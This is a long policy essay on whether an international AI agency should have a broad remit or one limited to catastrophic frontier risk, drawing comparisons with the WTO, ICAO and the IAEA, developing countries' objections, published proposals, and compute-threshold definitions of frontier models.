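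Institutions can share a field without conflict, however. Oberthür and Gehring, who opposed a World Environment Organization, found that tensions between environmental institutions were relatively rare and that the institutions had handled them fairly well. That finding weakens the case for a central body, as they intended, but also the prediction that a new body would be in constant conflict with existing ones.

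Conflict is more likely when one body has much more power than the others. Cihon and colleagues describe how drafters of environmental treaties have avoided trade measures for fear of conflicting with WTO rules. The WTO had this effect without taking over any environmental treaty. A broad AI agency with binding powers could similarly discourage health or labor bodies from setting their own rules for AI. An agency that only gave advice would be much less likely to discourage them.

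### Breadth against depth

Cihon and colleagues argue that an agreement rarely has both many members and strict rules. Negotiators of the 2015 Paris Agreement on climate change gave it few legal obligations so that the US president could join without a Senate vote. The United States later withdrew, but the weaker rules remained for everyone else. Cihon and colleagues conclude that a central AI body will probably have to restrict its membership to have strong powers. Kerry and colleagues likewise expect the deepest cooperation among allies and only narrow agreement in larger groups.

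A treaty that covers more subjects gives each government more to object to. A government might accept tests of whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon, but refuse any limits on police surveillance. If one treaty covered both, that government might reject the whole treaty.

The WTO is a counterexample, since its rules cover goods, services and intellectual property and are stricter than most international law. Oberthür and Gehring explain why breadth helps. An agreement on cars alone would benefit countries that export cars and offer little to those that import them. Once negotiators add farm products, services and patents, every country can gain something. Members can also shut out a country that keeps its own market closed.

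Environmental agreements seldom offer this kind of leverage. Nobody can exclude a country from the benefits of a repaired ozone layer. Other governments also could not credibly threaten to stop protecting the ozone layer until the United States cut its greenhouse gas emissions, because they would suffer as much as the Americans.

Although the WTO covers almost every product, its mandate is also narrow, because it deals mainly with one kind of government act, the trade measure. Biermann and Simonis point out that disputes over tariffs or import rules concern concrete acts that anyone can measure. The WTO doesn't approve medicines or inspect factories. An AI body built on the same plan might cover models for every purpose but control only one step, such as their release. That would be far less intrusive than regulating all their uses.

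Trade talks have become much slower as they have grown. In 1947, 19 countries took eight months to agree on tariff cuts of 26 percent, according to figures that Cihon and colleagues cite. In the round that began in 1986, 125 parties took 91 months to agree on cuts of 38 percent.

Countries can bargain over access to AI, as they do over trade, because those with advanced chips and models can withhold them. Protection against an engineered pandemic is more like protection of the ozone layer, because a state that rejects the rules still benefits when others follow them. By Oberthür and Gehring's reasoning, a somewhat wider mandate could strengthen an AI agency if it let poorer countries accept safety rules in exchange for access. Extending the mandate to hiring software and medical devices would create more disagreements while adding very little that negotiators could trade.

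A narrow subject doesn't guarantee agreement either. Nabil cites a non-binding 2023 General Assembly resolution that only stressed the need to address autonomous weapons. Five countries voted against it, including Russia and India, and eight abstained, including China and Israel. He takes this as a sign that agreement on vaguer and wider subjects would be even harder. That is plausible, but the vote also suggests that military stakes can block an agreement however narrow its subject.

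States could reduce the problem by accepting obligations one at a time, as they do with ILO conventions. Cihon and colleagues discuss a plan to divide the rules for military AI into separate treaties on testing, liability and limits on use, so that powerful countries could ratify at least some of them. But each country would probably choose the treaties it found least burdensome.

### How the agency's powers change the answer

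In the environmental debate, Oberthür and Gehring also compared three designs. An umbrella organization would house the existing treaties and leave their decisions alone. They considered this design largely symbolic. An organization like the WTO would merge the separate talks into huge negotiating rounds and overload them. An organization like the EU, with majority voting and strong enforcement, might improve matters, but they called it "grossly utopian" because states would have to surrender so much control. They concluded that no design could be realistic, significant and beneficial at once.

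The table makes a similar comparison for AI, showing what a broad agency would face with software used in hiring under three sets of powers.

| What the agency may do | Expertise it would need | Likely conflict with the ILO | What states would have to accept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publish research and incident reports | Some, much of it from outside specialists | Little | Funding and some sharing of information |
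| Write voluntary standards | Permanent staff who know employment as well as AI | Some, if the standards depart from ILO conventions | Pressure to follow the standards |
| License or ban products | Enough to defend every decision against the maker | Direct | International authority over their own companies |

Expertise and conflict thus become serious obstacles only as the agency's powers grow. The legal problem depends mostly on how states draft the founding treaty, and military AI is the hard case. The trade-off between breadth and depth applies at every level because it affects which powers states would grant. Governments that would let an agency study every use of AI are unlikely to let it license every use. An agency with both a very wide remit and strong powers would overreach, but states are also least likely to create one.

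The more realistic worry about a broad agency is that it would be too weak to matter. Oberthür and Gehring's assessment of umbrella organizations supports this, but they were writing about a field in which other institutions already made the important rules. No international body makes such rules for building AI models, so even modest powers could add something. Without any power to give orders, a broad agency could still collect reports from the hospital, the employer and the army, and notice that the same model had failed in all three.

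Publicity alone can also have some effect on governments. Biermann and Simonis cite research finding that, under Europe's air pollution agreements, clear comparisons between countries prompted important political initiatives in those that lagged behind. They wanted the organization they proposed to publish such comparisons for the environment. An AI agency could compare how well each country tests its developers' models, without taking any decision away from WHO or the ILO.

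## What an agency for one part of AI would leave out

A narrow agency would avoid most conflicts with the WHO, the ILO and other existing bodies, but critics object that it would not address most of AI's harms. It could test whether a model helps people make biological weapons, but it would have no authority over a bank that used the same model to refuse loans.

### Harms outside the remit

The Carnegie Endowment lists about a dozen dangers that policymakers and researchers in richer countries associate with AI. A narrow agency would clearly cover two of them: easier access to biological and nuclear weapons, and a superintelligence that acts against its creators' interests. It might also cover cyberattacks, and some military uses if states allowed it. It would not cover disinformation, biased algorithms, mass surveillance, unemployment or growing inequality.

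The table gives an example of each of the main harms that a narrow agency would not touch.

| Harm | Example | International bodies already involved |
|---|---|---|
| Discrimination | A credit-scoring model turns down street traders because they have no payslips | UN human rights committees |
| Surveillance | Police use a model to identify everyone at a protest | UN human rights office and committees |
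| Job loss | A company automates its customer service and closes a call center abroad | ILO |
| Trade barriers | A government shuts out a foreign model to protect its own developers | WTO |
| Medical safety | A model mistranslates a prescription | WHO |
| Unequal access | A university cannot afford the computing power to train or test models | ITU, UNESCO and the UN Development Programme, mostly through training and advice |

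Some international rules or guidance, however weak, already exist for the first five rows. Much less exists for unequal access, because reducing it takes money for data centers and electricity as well as rules.

Orembo (2026), in *Why the Global AI Safety Agenda Cannot See African Harms*, separates "model risks", such as deception or help with weapons, from "deployment risks", which arise when institutions use a model. A model can pass every frontier safety test and still do damage in a country where people cannot appeal an automated decision. Orembo also cites the UN's scientific panel on AI, which reported that machines had mistranslated antibiotics as insecticides.

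That last example is partly an upstream problem. An agency that already had access to the model could probably test it on medical terms in a few dozen African languages at modest extra cost, but a mandate limited to catastrophic risk would not allow this. A narrow agency would therefore leave out some work that it would be well placed to do.

### Why many developing countries object

The Group of 77, a UN bloc of more than 130 developing countries, issued a joint statement with China in July 2026 at the UN's first Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva. In it, the Group of 77 (2026) called AI "first and foremost, a development issue" and asked for technology transfer, permanent programs to build up universities and regulators, and voluntary financing to pay for them. The South Centre, a policy research organization set up by developing countries, asked for a Global Fund on AI and mandatory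 technology transfer in its *Statement to the First Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2026).

These governments believe they have a lot to gain. The International Monetary Fund estimates that AI could add about 4 percent to sub-Saharan Africa's economy over ten years under the right conditions, according to *Developing nations demand greater say in AI governance* (2026), a Reuters report published by Dunya News. An agency that only tested frontier models for catastrophic risk would do nothing to create those conditions.

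A narrow agency could even make access to AI worse. If it could delay a model's release, hospitals and schools in countries that build no frontier models would have to wait too. Pakistan's foreign minister, Mohammad Ishaq Dar, told the Security Council in September 2026 that his country took seriously the calls to slow frontier AI, but that "pacing must not become a new form of gatekeeping". *What Non-Western Governments Said About AI at the UN* (Jahangir and Hendrix, 2026) collects this and similar statements. Nigeria's vice president said that his country refused "to surrender our technological future to paranoia".

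A third complaint is about who writes the rules. At the same Security Council meeting, the foreign minister of the Democratic Republic of Congo said that developing countries should not merely receive standards they had little part in writing. States could meet this demand within a narrow agency by giving every member a vote and recruiting evaluators from more countries, but votes would not give developing countries computing power.

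Iluobe and Selvan (2026), in *Intelligent Cause Prioritisation?*, tried to measure these priorities in Africa. They read 35 speeches and statements from ten governments and the African Union, and AI strategies from thirteen countries and the Union. They rated the emphasis on development as high in every strategy. They rated attention to safety as low in six of the thirteen national strategies and high in only two, Nigeria's and Morocco's. When governments discussed safety, they mostly meant disinformation, privacy, bias, cybersecurity and jobs. The ratings are the researchers' own judgments of public documents, so they reflect what governments choose to emphasize, which may differ from what they would accept in a negotiation.

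Iluobe and Selvan don't endorse these priorities. They argue that longer-term dangers cross borders and that national parliaments cannot manage them alone. Abungu, Iradukunda and colleagues go further in *Why Global South Countries Need to Care About Highly Capable AI* (2024), arguing that very capable AI would harm many poorer countries most because they have weaker institutions, more armed conflict and economies that depend on cheap labor.

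This is a good reason for developing countries to care about frontier models, but it is a weaker argument for a narrow agency than it first appears. Abungu and colleagues discuss six dangers: economic decline, deadlier wars, lasting authoritarian rule, mass manipulation, cultural subordination, and AI that acts against human values and causes great loss of life. Only the last clearly falls within a narrow agency's mandate. Very capable models could also cause the other five, but an agency restricted to mass-casualty weapons and loss of control would have no mandate to prevent them.

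Developing countries also disagree with one another. Türkiye's president called for a UN convention on AI in September 2026, while Argentina's president opposed regulating in advance. India's technology minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, wrote in a foreword to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* that safety and security remain critical priorities, and that fair access to computing power and data is also essential. A government with that view might well join a narrow agency if joining also brought some help with access.

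### Whether catastrophe crowds out other concerns

Some critics expect an agency focused on AI catastrophes to take attention and money away from harms already happening. *Big bang, low bar* quotes the editors of *Nature*, who in 2023 urged people to stop talking about a future AI doomsday when AI poses risks today.

Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested the claim in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, using three online experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and the United Kingdom. Some participants read five news headlines about AI as a threat to humanity, others read about its immediate harms or benefits, and a control group read nothing. All then rated how likely or serious various outcomes would be.

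The headlines about existential threats made people somewhat more worried about those threats, but did not consistently reduce their concern about bias, misinformation or job losses. The one sign of distraction came in the second experiment, where people who had read about existential threats rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, which narrowly missed statistical significance after correction for multiple tests. In the third and largest experiment, the difference was 0.11 points in the other direction and could easily have been due to chance.

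This is fairly good evidence about public opinion but weak evidence about budgets. A foreign ministry with a fixed sum for international organizations may have to choose between two problems, even if people can worry about both at once. A narrow agency would also recruit machine learning specialists whom WHO and the ILO need. To show that a new agency crowds out existing bodies, critics would need figures on what donors gave those bodies before and after setting it up, and on where its staff came from.

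### Civil aviation without military aircraft

Two agencies that people often propose as models for AI have large, deliberate gaps in what they cover. ICAO, the UN's civil aviation agency, is the clearer case because its founding treaty states the exclusion explicitly. Article 3 of the *Convention on International Civil Aviation* (1944) applies the treaty only to civil aircraft and excludes "state aircraft", meaning those used in military, customs and police services. Each government regulates its own state aircraft, and the treaty requires only that it have "due regard" for the safety of civil aircraft and get permission before flying state aircraft over another country.

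ICAO has done well within its remit. Heffernan and Schwartz, in a chapter of Microsoft's *Global Governance* (2024), credit it with standards for collision-warning systems, flight recorders and the transport of flammable batteries. They find it much weaker on economic matters and security, although the treaty covers parts of both. Governments mostly trade the right to fly scheduled routes in bilateral deals, which has left airlines with more restrictions on foreign ownership than most industries have. The United States and other countries have also set their own security screening rules and can turn away airlines that don't comply.

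The exclusion of state aircraft has also caused problems. In 1983 a Soviet fighter shot down a Korean airliner that had strayed into Soviet airspace, killing all 269 people on board. ICAO's remit covered the airliner but not the fighter. ICAO's members responded in 1984 by adopting Article 3 *bis*, an amendment requiring states to refrain from using weapons against civil aircraft in flight. It did not take effect until 1998.

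Pilots have also complained that governments apply the distinction inconsistently, according to ICAO's *Secretariat Study on "Civil/State Aircraft"* (1994). Because the treaty classifies aircraft by use, the same type of plane can be civil on one flight and military on the next. An airliner that an army charters to carry troops is hard to classify. General-purpose AI would create many more such cases, since one model can serve a hospital and an army at the same time.

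### Nuclear inspections without disarmament

The IAEA's limits come from two texts. Its Statute gives it the tasks of checking nuclear material and spreading the peaceful use of atomic energy. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 then made those checks compulsory for most of the world by requiring members without nuclear weapons to accept IAEA inspection of all their nuclear material in peaceful use. The five nuclear powers the treaty recognizes (the United States, Russia, the United Kingdom, France and China) have no such duty, although each has volunteered some civilian sites for inspection.

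The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty leaves disarmament to the nuclear powers. It obliges its members to negotiate disarmament in good faith, but sets no deadline and gives the IAEA no authority over existing arsenals. Washington and Moscow have instead limited their weapons through treaties with each other, using their own inspectors.

Nine countries still have about 12,000 nuclear warheads between them, and the IAEA can do nothing about them. The treaty's unequal duties have also kept some countries from joining. India called the treaty discriminatory, refused to sign and later built nuclear weapons.

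Other countries accepted intrusive inspections partly because they got something in return. Just Security's *The Tragedy of AI Governance* calls this a "grand bargain", in which states share the benefits of nuclear technology widely and the recipients promise not to make weapons with it. Morse, in another chapter of the Microsoft collection, notes that the IAEA helps developing countries plan their energy supply and handle radiation safely, and considers this help an important part of the bargain.

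A similar exchange for AI, offering computing power and training in return for accepting inspections, would meet part of the Group of 77's demands. But the IAEA's bargain relied on materials that were scarce and well defined. Just Security points out that AI is a much looser category and that turning it into a weapon may be neither expensive nor hard to hide. A promise not to misuse AI would therefore be harder to verify.

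### Too small, wrong or harmful

People who complain that an agency would govern "only a slice" of AI may be making one of three claims, each of which needs different evidence: that the part it governs is too small to matter, that it is the wrong part, or that creating the agency would weaken work on everything else.

A critic who thinks an agency for one part of AI would cover too little would have to show that little of the total harm from AI comes from that part. Records of past incidents cannot settle this, because almost all the harm so far has been ordinary rather than catastrophic. The expected harm from a catastrophe depends on its probability as well as its size. If an AI-assisted pandemic that killed ten million people had a one-in-a-thousand chance of happening each year, the expected toll would be 10,000 deaths a year, but with a one-in-a-million chance it would be ten. The estimate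 therefore depends almost entirely on a probability that nobody can measure well.

ICAO and the IAEA show that an agency can be useful without covering most of a technology, which answers a cruder version of this complaint. Both have made their own part of the field safer despite very large exclusions, military aircraft for ICAO and nuclear arsenals for the IAEA.

Some critics accept that a narrow agency might work but want the effort to go to other parts of AI. They would need to show that other harms are larger, or that the same money would prevent more harm if spent on them. Orembo's examples show that frontier tests miss serious problems, but not how these compare in scale with a catastrophe. Neither agency's history is evidence against this objection, and the IAEA's gives it some support. Its inspectors spend most of their time in countries without nuclear weapons, because the nuclear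 powers would not accept the same duties. An AI agency's remit could likewise depend more on what the most powerful countries will tolerate than on where the danger lies.

The most serious of the three complaints is that a new agency would weaken other work, because this would count against a narrow agency even if catastrophic risk were large. Hoes and Gilardi's results are evidence against the part about public attention, but the part about money is still open. ICAO and the IAEA are poor tests of the part about money, since neither began in a field where established bodies were already competing for the same funds and specialists.

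ICAO's experience suggests that adding subjects has its own risks. Its members asked it to deal with aircraft emissions, and the resulting scheme has divided them. China and Russia declined to join the voluntary first phase. Heffernan and Schwartz warn that if the compromise collapses, it could also weaken ICAO's authority over safety. An AI agency that took on trade or labor disputes to satisfy its critics might similarly endanger its safety work.

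An agency's remit can also grow. The IAEA has added nuclear safety and security to its original work, and Morse finds that most international organizations expand their mandates. A narrow AI agency could start with weapons and loss of control, then take on medical mistranslation once its members trusted it to test models.

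## The case for an agency limited to catastrophic risk from frontier AI

Defenders of a narrow agency accept that AI as a whole is too spread out for one body. They argue that catastrophic risk from frontier AI is different, because it forms a field of its own. Aviation and nuclear power suggest five things that make a field manageable for a single agency:

- It has few regulated parties, so a modest staff can keep track of them all.
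- It has a common point of intervention, meaning a step that every dangerous project must take and that inspectors can observe. A nuclear weapons program, for example, has to obtain enriched uranium or plutonium.
- It calls for one main body of expertise, so the same staff can judge most cases.
- Its harms cross borders. Otherwise national regulators could handle them alone.
- It has no existing owner, so the agency would not have to take the task from another international body.

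An agency can sometimes work without one of these. There are too many airlines for ICAO to supervise, so it audits the governments that supervise them.

### Developers and computing power

A rule about AI in hiring has to reach millions of employers. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, estimated that international rules for frontier AI could focus on five to ten very large companies, each able to carry out a frontier training run only once or twice a year. By that estimate, an agency would have to follow five to twenty runs a year. It might have to test more models than that, since a company can develop several products from one run.

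The AI supply chain is concentrated too. Belfield compares it with the goods controlled by the Nuclear Suppliers Group, a set of countries that coordinate their nuclear exports. Each of those goods has between 6 and 59 manufacturers worldwide, while many steps in the AI chain have only one to three. Cost keeps most newcomers out. Training GPT-4 took 10,000 times as much computation as training GPT-2, and Belfield thought another 10,000-fold increase was possible by 2030. A run of that size would need tens of millions of advanced chips, 5 gigawatts of power and hundreds of billions of dollars.

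These figures date from 2024, and the number of developers could grow. ICT4Peace's *Sovereignty, Access, and Extreme Risks* (2026) describes states "pouring money" into national computing infrastructure and domestically trained models. Each national project that reached the frontier would give the agency another developer to regulate. Even OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023), which proposed an agency like the IAEA for the most powerful systems, warned that the number of organizations trying to build them was rising fast.

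Falling costs have a similar effect. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) cites estimates that the computing cost of reaching a fixed level of performance drops about tenfold every two years. At that rate, matching a model that cost $1 billion to train would cost about $10 million four years later. Frontier models might still come from only a few companies, but many more companies could match earlier frontier models.

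Belfield's plan would regulate training runs above a compute threshold. Like uranium enrichment, a frontier run requires a large, expensive facility that is hard to hide. Governments would require a risk assessment before the run, reports on data center use, and independent tests before the model is released. An international agency would write common standards for these steps, check that countries applied them, and perhaps eventually inspect data centers itself.

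The plan depends on more computing power continuing to produce more capable models. Belfield acknowledges that the training run would be a much worse place to intervene if progress came mainly from better algorithms, or if developers could spread a run across many small sites.

Several international proposals, including Belfield's, also depend on technology that isn't yet good enough for governance, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026). Examples include chips that meter their own use and cryptographic proof that a training run followed the rules. This mostly affects the later stages of Belfield's plan. Monitoring would begin by checking whether companies had published the safety policies they promised and whether independent testers' findings matched those policies, which takes no special hardware.

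In *Proposal for an International AI Governance Organisation to Prevent Catastrophic AI Outcomes*, a paper from Budapest Business University, Bayer considers AI development too decentralized to compare closely with nuclear energy. Bayer would intervene at a different point by controlling the application programming interface (API), the connection through which a customer's software sends requests to a model on the developer's servers. The agency would keep a register of APIs for high-risk models and could revoke access when someone broke its rules.

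Bayer concedes that people could get around the register with private, copied or unregistered APIs. Users also don't need an API if a developer publishes the model for anyone to download. An agency that revoked access would directly affect downstream users. A clinic might lose its diagnostic tool because of something the tool's supplier did, and health regulators would want a say in that.

### Expertise, borders and existing bodies

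Testing frontier models takes more than one kind of expert. In 2024 Belfield expected government AI safety institutes to test whether models could help with cyberattacks or with biological, chemical and nuclear weapons, and whether they could act autonomously over long periods. Machine learning specialists can get a model to reveal what it knows about growing a virus, but a virologist has to judge whether the instructions would work. Belfield suggests that the institutes could divide the work, with one concentrating on biology and another on models' internal workings. A single agency could divide it among departments. It would still need a much smaller range of skills than a broad agency, which would also have to understand radiology and labor law.

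The case is stronger for risks that cross borders. In *International Governance of Civilian AI*, Trager, Harack and colleagues (2023) point out that people can use many models online from anywhere, that someone might steal a model and run it elsewhere, and that a pathogen designed with AI in one country could be released in another. Running a trained model takes far less computing power than training it, so a stolen copy would be useful to many groups that could never have trained one. Ho and colleagues add that countries may be reluctant to regulate their own developers because they fear falling behind rivals.

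Other AI harms also cross borders, as when a hiring model built in one country discriminates against applicants in another. The second country can ban that model from its workplaces, but it has no similar way to keep out a pandemic. Its safety depends on what other governments require of their AI developers, which is a good reason for an international rule.

No international body is responsible for testing models before release. Chatham House, a London think tank, finds that none of the institutions working on AI, including the UN, the OECD and the G20, has made substantial progress on governing it globally or looks well suited to managing a global AI crisis. It partly blames their lack of enforcement powers and the UN's general inability to override the political will of states. A new agency would probably have the same weakness. It would be responsible for testing models, but existing bodies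 would deal with some of the harms if they happened, as WHO would with a pandemic.

### What the proposals include and leave out

People who want an international agency for AI have proposed different mandates for it. The most recent proposal in the table is in *We can’t wait for an AI crisis before taking action*, by Chesterman and Hall (2026), two professors who were involved in the UN's advisory body on AI.

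| Proposal | What the agency would cover | What it would leave out |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Existential risk from systems above a capability or compute threshold | What AI may say, and all models below the threshold |
| Ho and colleagues | Advanced systems that pose significant global risks | AI tools safe enough to be freely available |
| Trager and colleagues | Civilian frontier models that could threaten public safety | Military and intelligence AI |
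| Belfield | Safety of frontier models and wider access to them | Other kinds of AI |
| Bayer | Catastrophes caused by the misuse or failure of advanced AI | Privacy, bias and market regulation |
| Chesterman and Hall | Safety testing, incident reports, help for national regulators and the sharing of benefits | Licensing of every model |

OpenAI's founders wanted a narrow mandate because they thought that applying the same standards to much weaker systems would distract the agency from the dangerous ones. They also had a commercial interest in this limit. They wrote that the systems of 2023 carried risks comparable to those of other internet technologies, which would have exempted everything OpenAI was then selling from the agency's oversight.

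Bayer argues that a treaty limited to catastrophic risk has the best chance of wide support, because governments disagree deeply about privacy and bias but all want to avoid a global catastrophe. Bayer also expects that the organization could later add branches for ethics, human rights and data governance. That prospect might deter governments that would join only because the treaty leaves those subjects out.

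Trager and colleagues limit their proposed International AI Organization mainly by having it certify countries, while national regulators supervise the companies. The organization would check that each country's rules and enforcement met a common minimum. Companies would not have to open their laboratories to foreign inspectors, which should reduce fears about stolen secrets. Countries without enough specialists could ask the organization to monitor companies for them.

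The method resembles ICAO's audits of governments. ICAO can't ground planes, but the US Federal Aviation Administration can bar a country's airlines from the United States if the country doesn't meet ICAO standards, and China and the EU have related policies. Losing access to those markets is usually a stronger threat than a critical report.

For AI, certified countries would ban imports of goods whose supply chains include AI from uncertified countries. They could also refuse to export advanced chips to those countries. Trager and colleagues suggest requiring countries to enforce such trade restrictions to be certified, so that a country could not easily join and then ignore violations by others.

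This would give a narrow agency wide influence. A manufacturer might use an uncertified model to design a car, write its software or plan its deliveries, and any of these uses could subject the car to the import ban. The rules would still be about frontier AI, but enforcing them would affect ordinary trade and could lead to disputes at the WTO. Trager and colleagues devote an appendix to whether such restrictions would comply with trade law.

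Proponents of a civilian system leave out military AI because they expect most frontier development, and the first serious risks, to come from private companies. They also think arms control will take longer and that a civilian system could serve as a trial for it. But a government could escape the civilian rules by putting a project under military control. The Chicago Convention on civil aviation has a similar exemption for state aircraft.

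Belfield's agency would inspect individual companies and data centers, as the IAEA inspects nuclear facilities. It is one of four institutions in the plan:

1. National regulators would apply extra rules to the largest training runs.
2. An International AI Agency would bring those rules into line with one another, monitor compliance and promote wider access to frontier AI.
3. A Secure Chips Agreement would stop countries from importing the most advanced chips unless the agency had certified their rules.
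4. A partnership of companies and governments, led by the United States, would eventually carry out frontier training runs jointly.

The agency's task of widening access follows the IAEA's bargain of help in return for inspections. But that task extends the mandate beyond catastrophic risk, and the partnership might give the United States more influence than many countries would accept.

Ho and colleagues divide similar work among four institutions. A scientific commission would assess the risks and opportunities of AI, a governance organization would set safety standards and perhaps monitor compliance, a third body would widen access to the technology, and a research project would work on making AI safer. This division keeps the governance organization's mandate narrow. It also separates two tasks that can conflict, since widening access to powerful models makes it harder to contain dangerous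 capabilities. But it weakens the governance organization's bargaining power, because the organization would no longer control the benefits it could offer in return for compliance. Ho and colleagues suggest making access to the shared technology conditional on joining the safety regime.

They acknowledge that keeping to the intended scope is difficult. Billions of people already use AI, and a model at the frontier one year may be outdated and widely available the next.

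These papers reach similar conclusions, but not always independently. Lewis Ho and Robert Trager each contributed to the other's paper. The paper on four institutions had eleven authors, of whom three worked at Google DeepMind and one at OpenAI, both of which the governance organization would regulate. That doesn't discredit the proposals, and people who build frontier models know a lot about what an agency could realistically inspect. But these companies' support for a narrow mandate is weaker evidence than support from a government or a hospital association would be.

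Chesterman and Hall want an agency with a considerably wider remit. They worry about schools, hospitals, labor markets and poorer countries as well as catastrophe, and they think the first AI crisis could be a financial shock or sudden job losses. Their agency would maintain a body of evidence, support common standards for testing and incident reports, help governments build up their own regulators, and give countries a trusted place to share information about frontier risks. It would not be a "world government for AI", and a coalition of willing states could start it without waiting for the United States and China.

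This agency would have a broad remit but modest powers, so it would probably avoid serious conflict with WHO or the ILO. The article therefore supports creating an agency, but not restricting it to catastrophic risk.

### Which tasks benefit from international cooperation

The proposals mostly begin with a danger and design an institution to deal with it. Dennis, Clare and colleagues (2024), in *What Should Be Internationalised in AI Governance?*, began with the work to be done. They took nine areas of policy on data, computing power and models, and asked how strongly four factors would encourage governments to handle each one internationally. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* uses the same factors:

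- Cross-border externalities are effects on people in other countries.
- Regulatory arbitrage occurs when companies move to places with weaker rules.
- Uneven governance capacity means that some governments lack the staff or knowledge to regulate well.
- Interoperability is the ability of different countries' rules and technical standards to work together.

Five areas came out as strong candidates for international governance, and four had lower or mixed benefits.

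| Policy area | What it involves | Benefit of international governance |
|---|---|---|
| Compute-provider oversight | Supervising companies that supply large-scale computing power | Strong |
| Content provenance | Tracing where images, text and other media came from | Strong |
| Model evaluations | Testing what models can do and how they behave | Strong |
| Incident monitoring | Collecting and comparing reports of failures and misuse | Strong |
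| Risk management protocols | Setting out how developers should identify and reduce risks | Strong |
| Data privacy | Protecting personal information | Lower or mixed |
| Data provenance | Recording where training data came from | Lower or mixed |
| Chip distribution | Deciding who can obtain advanced chips | Lower or mixed |
| Bias mitigation | Reducing unfair treatment of particular groups | Lower or mixed |

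In incident monitoring, the factors can all support the same conclusion. Suppose thieves steal a frontier model from a company in one country and run it in a second to attack hospitals in a third. The harm crosses borders, and the third country may not know about the theft. If only the first country requires companies to report thefts, a developer that wants to avoid embarrassment has a reason to move elsewhere. Many governments lack the specialists to investigate, so they would benefit from other countries' findings. And if each country defines an incident differently, the reports will be hard to combine.

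*When should an AI incident trigger an international response* proposes in more detail how a narrow trigger might work. Investigators would first check that AI had helped cause the incident and that the incident was not a military matter. They would then alert other countries immediately if a model had helped someone with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, if someone had stolen a model, or if a developer had lost control of one. They would not wait for proof of harm, because the time to respond could be short and no single government or company would see the whole chain of events. For other incidents, they would consider how severe the harm was and whether countries needed to act together to contain it.

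The same four factors make a weaker case for international rules on bias. A biased hiring model mostly harms people in the country that uses it, and that country's courts can apply their own discrimination law. Countries also disagree about which groups the law should protect, so a single standard might satisfy few of them. Uneven capacity does support international involvement, because a small labor ministry may have nobody who can test the software. The ministry might need help from abroad, but not necessarily an international rule. *What should be internationalised in AI Governance?*, a summary by the Centre for Future Generations, one of the organizations behind the study, recommends national governance or less international involvement for all four areas where the case is weaker.

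These results support part of the case for a narrow agency. Model evaluations, compute-provider oversight and risk management protocols are mostly upstream work, and a frontier agency would need all three. Bias and privacy, which Bayer would exclude, are among the weaker areas. Two other results fit that case poorly. Tracing media is a strong candidate, but it mainly helps against deepfakes and disinformation, which a narrow agency would not cover. Chip distribution is one of the weaker areas, although Belfield and Trager and colleagues would both use access to chips to make countries comply. That result could be compatible with their proposals, because controlling chips could help enforce other rules even if it had few benefits of its own.

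The method also can't show where catastrophic risk should begin or end, because none of the four factors measures how severe a harm is. Under those factors, a harmless but confusing difference between technical standards could be a better reason to cooperate than a terrible harm confined to one country. Governments would have to decide separately how much weight to give severity, and how to rank an area in which one factor is strong and the others are weak.

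All four factors favor cooperation, so a full decision would also need to weigh the costs. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists several, including lost sovereignty, slow negotiations and fewer chances for countries to try different rules and learn from one another. Even in an area where cooperation has strong benefits, it could be a poor choice if agreement took ten years.

A strong case for cooperation also does not show that one agency should do the work. National institutes could share test results through a network, and a separate body could collect incident reports. If governments chose a single agency, its work in most of the areas where the case for cooperation is strong would be as useful for ordinary failures as for catastrophic ones. An incident database, for example, could record a faulty diagnosis as easily as a stolen model.

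## How the limits of a frontier agency could be defined

A treaty that limits an agency to frontier AI has to state which models or companies count as frontier. Lawmakers have struggled even to define AI. Weitzel's *Defining Artificial Intelligence* examined one hundred legal definitions from 62 jurisdictions and international bodies, and found that a third of the jurisdictions had no definition and another quarter used wording that would cover a dollar-store calculator. Wording that loose in a treaty would extend the agency's authority beyond frontier AI.

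An agency's limits could be defined more tightly by measuring the computation used to train a model, testing what the model can do, considering the size of its developer, or tracking the chips.

| Rule | What it measures | Who can measure it | What it covers by mistake | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Operations used to train a model | The developer and the company that supplies the computing power | Large models with no dangerous abilities | Small models with dangerous abilities |
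| Tested capability | Scores on tests of general or dangerous skills | Anyone with enough access to the model | Models that do well in tests but add little danger | Abilities that nobody tests for or that a developer hides |
| Developer | A company's yearly spending or revenue | Auditors and tax authorities | Rich companies with harmless models | Small developers, and models well behind the frontier |
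| Hardware | Number and power of advanced chips | Chipmakers, data center owners and customs officers | Data centers that run ordinary services | Smuggled chips, and training spread over many sites |

### Training compute

For a language model, the usual estimate of the computation used in training is:

training compute in FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

The parameters are the numerical values set during training, and tokens are the short pieces of text, often parts of words, that the model learns from. The 6 is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each token, with about two to make a prediction and about four more to work out how to correct it.

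Suppose a developer trains a model with 400 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens:

6 × (4 × 10¹¹) × (1.5 × 10¹³) = 3.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP

This is a realistic size. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, puts Meta's Llama 3.1 405B at 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The formula also matches an example from the European Commission's guidelines, reported by PPC Land, in which a model with 3.8 billion parameters and 3.3 trillion training tokens comes to 7.5 × 10²² FLOP. An inspector who distrusts a developer's token count can estimate the compute from the hardware instead. In another of the Commission's examples, 370,000 hours of H100 chip time came to 6.5 × 10²³ FLOP, or about 490 trillion operations per chip per second.

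The example model, trained with 3.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, would give its developer extra duties in the European Union but not in California. The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has "high impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. Its developer must notify the Commission, test the model, reduce serious risks and report incidents. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act of 2025, known as SB 53, sets a higher threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP and counts later fine-tuning as well as the original training run. Its heaviest duties apply only to developers with yearly revenue above $500 million.

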